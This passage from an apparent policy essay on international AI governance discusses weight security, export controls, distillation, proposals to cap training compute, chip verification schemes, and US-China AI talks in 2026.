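States could most easily agree on protecting weights against theft. A closed developer and its government want to keep the developer's weights from thieves whether or not others protect theirs, so security standards avoid much of the participation problem. An agreement would still help when a company stores copies in several countries, because a thief needs only the least secure copy. States could base the standards on the storage conditions in the American rule of January 2025. They could start with a small group of allies, possibly in the working group on security that the San Francisco signatories proposed.

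States might also agree to limit transfers of the few closed models they consider most dangerous. Only a handful of developers can train them. The US and Chinese governments have both said they fear misuse by non-state actors, and neither country loses sales to the other by keeping such a model from criminals.

A short delay could be useful. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues note that people can modify open-weight models as they like and use them without oversight. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software six months before an open one can, the software's makers have six months to use the closed model to fix them.

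Rivals could go further and promise not to steal weights from each other. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It also did not cover spying for national security. The weights of a leading model have both commercial and military value, so a government that stole them could claim it had not broken a similar promise.

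A ban on theft or a licence for weights would also not stop developers from copying a model through its answers, because this involves no transfer of weights. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An agreement on distillation would have to distinguish copying from heavy but ordinary use, and only the company that runs the model has the records to do so.

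### Why even that might fail

In the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (July or August 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. He was writing about an American bill, but an international agreement would face the same choice. Exempting published weights would bring the danger back as soon as somebody published a model as capable as the controlled ones, while covering them would require the consent of the states whose companies publish weights, which have the most to lose from such an agreement.

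His argument is hard to rebut if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands permanently, but it has less force against an agreement that aims only to delay access. The length of that delay would depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which the parties to an agreement on closed weights would not control.

Others object that the controls would do harm. Truthout argues that closed services are not inherently safer, because their operators can hide flaws from public scrutiny, raise prices or withdraw access. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell, who take the risks of open models seriously, also say that such models allow more open research and testing. An agreement covering only closed weights would not affect that research at first, but governments could extend it later. The intrusion-software entry also burdened researchers its drafters had not meant to target.

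States would also have to keep revising the thresholds. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the figure of 10²⁶ operations over time. In September 2026, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, which would put its ordinary new products far above China's proposed threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower limits on operations, because they let a developer reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer operations. States would have to negotiate each revision, and a supplier regime that decides by consensus could take years to agree.

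China's draft may provide the first real evidence of whether a state will accept losses in order to restrict exports of model weights. If the automatic licences are a formality, Chinese developers will keep publishing as before. If officials hold back a model that a Chinese company wants to release, China will give up some of the foreign users and influence it has gained from open weights, and other governments will have more reason to think that a shared rule is possible.

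## Would the United States and China accept shared limits on training compute?

A limit on training compute, unlike a licence for model weights, would have to bind both the United States and China, which train most of the leading models. Neither government announced such a limit after their talks in 2026. The detailed proposals come from researchers, who disagree about whether to offer chips in exchange for regulation, cap the size of training runs, or cap it for only a few years.

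### Chips in return for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each state would regulate the largest training runs on its own territory, currently those above 10²⁶ operations. Developers would notify their government before a run and might later need its approval. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check each state's rules, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only states that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield would start with serial numbers and a chip registry, then add random audits and eventually features built into the chips.

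Belfield's plan relies on the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country without a chip industry would face much the same choice as Italy did with uranium in the 1970s.

China would have to let an outside body judge its regulation to buy chips that the United States now refuses to sell it. The United States would have to allow the sales once China passed, giving up controls it adopted to slow China down. Belfield also describes a separate project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, leaving agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that certification was meant to preserve the American lead.

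The agreement would not fix how large a training run may be. Two rivals with certified rules could both comply and still race.

### A cap on the size of training runs

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide cap, which they call a pause button. Chips might stop working after a set number of operations, or run only with a licence that has to be renewed. Registries would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and states could limit how many the factories make. One of the eight researchers belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.

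Regulatory proposals often use thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for a single training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips. About 100,000 H100s running at top speed would reach the cluster threshold. At 40 percent of that speed, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Inspectors who only counted chips would therefore learn that a state could break the cap on a single run, but not whether it had.

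A cap also doesn't stop progress, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less compute, and letting regulators act quickly. A government that signed would not know how tight the cap might become, which is a lot to ask of two military rivals. The researchers do not assume that the political will for a pause exists.

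### Five years, then a decision

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a shared cap on training compute should end. He starts from a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions include expert consensus that there are working methods for controlling very powerful AI. Finke assumes that China and the NATO states sign the agreement. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

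A party could also leave early, at four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume larger runs before a non-member overtook them.

The United States and China would worry about each other as well, and the number of chips each had would matter more than the notice period. Suppose the cap ends when the United States has a million chips as fast as the H100 and China has 100,000 (both numbers are invented). At 40 percent of top speed, the United States could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days, while China would need about 290. The end of a shared cap would therefore be much more dangerous for China. Also limiting how many chips each country could hold would reduce that danger, but the United States would then have to idle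 hardware it had paid for.

An end date makes an agreement easier to sign, but each side gains less from the other's commitment. Finke notes that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend its last months preparing larger runs. Governments could plan ahead too. If China expected to make many more chips of its own by the fifth year, it could accept the cap now and refuse to renew it.

### What inspectors would check

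*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early comparison of AI treaty verification with nuclear inspections. Baker wrote it mostly while working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He assumed that AI chips would contain a mechanism for checking how their owners used them, such as a log that reveals tampering. Inspectors would make sure that few advanced chips were running at undeclared sites and that the chips at declared sites still had the mechanism.

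They would track chips from the factory to the facility that destroys them. They would monitor factory output, film chips in transit and check random samples in data centres. Satellites and short-notice visits would help them investigate suspicious buildings.

Inspectors can check a smaller sample when a violation requires more chips. In a simplified version of Baker's formula, inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of catching a violation must check ln(0.1)/ln(1 − M/N) chips, where N is the number of declared chips and M is the number a violation would require. If a state declares a million chips and a violation requires 10,000, inspectors need to check about 230. If newer chips are two and a half times as fast, a violation requires only 4,000 and the sample rises to about 575.

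But inspecting a sample of declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. Baker's system depends on tracking chips from the factory, and companies have already sold large numbers without any international registry. Smugglers have taken some to China, and Malaysia's government has no record of who imports them. An agreement would have to begin with a worldwide count of chips and an estimate of how many it missed. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

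Baker roughly estimates that inspections would interrupt work worth 0.006 percent of world output, or $6 billion a year if world output is $100 trillion. The comparable figure for nuclear inspections is 0.002 percent. He deliberately made his estimate high by treating AI chips as if they produced all world output. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the mechanism into every chip, which he thought further research could make acceptable.

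The loss of secrecy is harder to estimate. States would have to disclose where their data centres are, and inspectors would come close to chips that hold military and commercial secrets. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design. A training cap is harder to check without exposing secrets, because inspectors have to learn something about what the chips have computed.

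The International Atomic Energy Agency's early agreements did not equip it to find secret nuclear facilities, and it missed them in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to ones they had visited, and states then gave the agency wider powers. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under them. He recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can quickly extend.

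He also notes that the nuclear powers volunteered to let the IAEA inspect their commercial plants. Other states had feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States would probably have to make a similar offer for its data centres, where its companies train the models that China most wants to match.

### What later work has added

Since 2023 researchers have described verification methods in more detail, but the papers by Belfield, Al Ramiah and Finke present designs and report no trials between governments. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the owner's secrets. But chips in a data centre that serves customers would also be busy, so a late answer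 would not prove cheating.

In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their mechanisms, particularly those requiring hardware changes, were not ready for use. Finke assumes that no party could switch off another's chips, and expects parties to comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. That is a weak deterrent to a rival that expects cheating to give it a decisive advantage.

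### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

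Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for a new round of government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirming that the two leaders had agreed to the talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

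When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel. But two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, and said its scope and operation were still unclear.

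The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control. The 2026 understanding covers more military decisions than the one Biden reached, but the evidence for it is weaker.

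| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | White House announced a dialogue in September | Foreign ministry announced an agreement to hold talks in May |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Also announced in September |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
| Wider AI cooperation | Trump opposed global regulation but urged care | Both sides pledged greater cooperation |
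| Limits on chips or training | None announced | None announced |

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that people had to watch it and be careful. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

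Trump took a similar position before the September summit, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured call for human control. Xi sounds more willing to accept shared rules, and in July he also asked for common technical standards. But China gives up nothing by making these appeals, and neither the standards nor the coordination he called for would require it to cap its training runs or admit inspectors.

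### How each government sees the other

American officials describe their lead in AI as protection against China, which gives them more reason to protect that lead than to accept an equal cap on training compute. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. The analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. After the May summit, Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

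Not all American politicians take this view. In November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Finke cites polls suggesting that the American and British publics could plausibly support limits, but he finds little data for most other countries. He recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which remedies they consider promising. Such a survey would be a better guide to whether the two sides could agree than general polls on AI.

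Chinese state media and commentators interpreted Washington's interest in talks as fear of losing the race. Asia Times (2026) reports that they also expected tighter controls and thought these would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media have a reason to sound confident, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

Chinese scholars have been more cautious. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, asked whether the governments could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the two countries could not easily change their strategic competition, but should stop domestic politics from controlling the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said he would judge the summits by whether they led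 to working arrangements. Like the Heritage Foundation, these scholars all expect the rivalry to continue.

Beijing may also distinguish between Trump and the rest of his government. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Trump is Xi's best option for stopping further export controls. The article reports that Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest controls. If so, a new chip rule may do little to reduce their trust in Trump. But his term ends in January 2029, so a five-year cap would also depend on his successor keeping the agreement.

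### How chip controls could block a limit

The United States issued its rule on foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to hold back China's whole AI industry, it will probably see an American proposal to cap training compute as another attempt to do so.

The controls also make it harder to agree on a fair limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States can use 100 units of compute for its largest run and China 30. If each halves its figure, the United States keeps 50 and China 15. China has good reason to reject that offer, because it preserves a lead that export controls helped to create. If both instead accept a cap of 30, the United States has good reason to refuse, because it would give up 70 units while China gave up nothing.

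The 1922 Washington naval treaty set unequal limits, allowing Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it gave Britain and the United States. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China has long refused to join limits on nuclear arsenals, and the Quincy Institute writes that Beijing used to justify this by pointing out that its forces were smaller and less advanced than those of the United States and Russia. In 2023 the US Defence Department estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 that the United States had deployed. Chip controls that keep China behind in AI allow it to make the same argument against limits on compute.

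This is the strongest case against the controls, but it doesn't show that they prevent all cooperation. Xi received Trump with unusual warmth two days after China threatened countermeasures, and the Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI and left out the chip dispute. But China gives up much less by agreeing to a dialogue and an incident channel than it would by accepting a cap.

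### How chip controls could make a limit possible

Enforcing a cap requires some way to find out who has large numbers of chips, and export controls already require suppliers to collect part of that information. Officials who license chips and check who uses foreign data centres could help build an international registry. Without some control over supply, a state that agreed to the cap could buy chips through a foreign company and train models abroad.

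The controls also give the United States something to offer China. It could offer better chips in return for inspections, much as Canada offered South Korea a reactor if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Garcia Herrero thinks that stopping the spiral of new restrictions is very important to China. Controls may also make China less confident of winning a race. In the earlier trust threshold example, if a state's gain from racing while its rival holds back falls from 6 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.71. China would then need less trust to accept a limit, which would make agreement easier unless the controls reduced its trust by even more.

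This leverage works only if the United States is willing to lift the controls. In November Bessent presented them as a way to protect the American lead, and said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. That suggests a modest relaxation would gain the United States little in negotiations, although Chinese demand for rented American chips abroad remains strong.

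The more serious difficulty is that if export controls keep China well behind, they give Washington less reason to offer an equal cap, even though they may make Beijing more willing to accept one. CBS News reported in September that Trump did not intend to slow AI down.

### What the nuclear record supports

The nuclear record suggests that rivals can agree on shared limits even during an embargo. While CoCom was restricting Western exports to the Soviet Union, the two superpowers remained hostile but still limited their nuclear tests and missiles and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

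But CoCom did not determine how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had, because the Soviet Union could build them without Western goods. American chip controls differ because they directly reduce China's supply of the computing power that a cap would limit. The superpowers did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, after it had finished testing. If China treats AI in the same way, controls that keep it behind will delay its agreement to a cap.

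Past efforts to pressure states by restricting supplies are also discouraging for Washington. The threat of losing nuclear fuel helped bring Italy, which had no weapons programme, into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but cutting India's supplies did not persuade it to join. China is more like India, because it has a large AI programme of its own and considers the technology important to its security. Trade pressure did help persuade China to adopt export controls in the 1990s, but those mainly limited what it sold to others.

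The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, which suggests an easier first step for the United States and China. They might agree to keep certain chips or models from other states and criminals before they limited their own training. China currently exports few advanced chips, so the United States can set conditions for most buyers without Chinese help. If Huawei begins to supply other countries on a large scale, the United States will need that help to enforce its conditions. Better Chinese chips could therefore make a joint rule for suppliers more likely, even though they weaken American leverage over a cap on training compute.

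Nuclear negotiators also shared a fear of nuclear war, and a comparable fear of AI is harder to find in 2026. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a cap would consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Speaking in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good". Baker warned in 2023 that governments gave AI security too low a priority to accept expensive inspections, though he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

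A serious AI accident could quickly change whether the United States and China would accept shared limits on training compute. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate a compute cap, so after a comparable shock they would have little to build on besides researchers' proposals.
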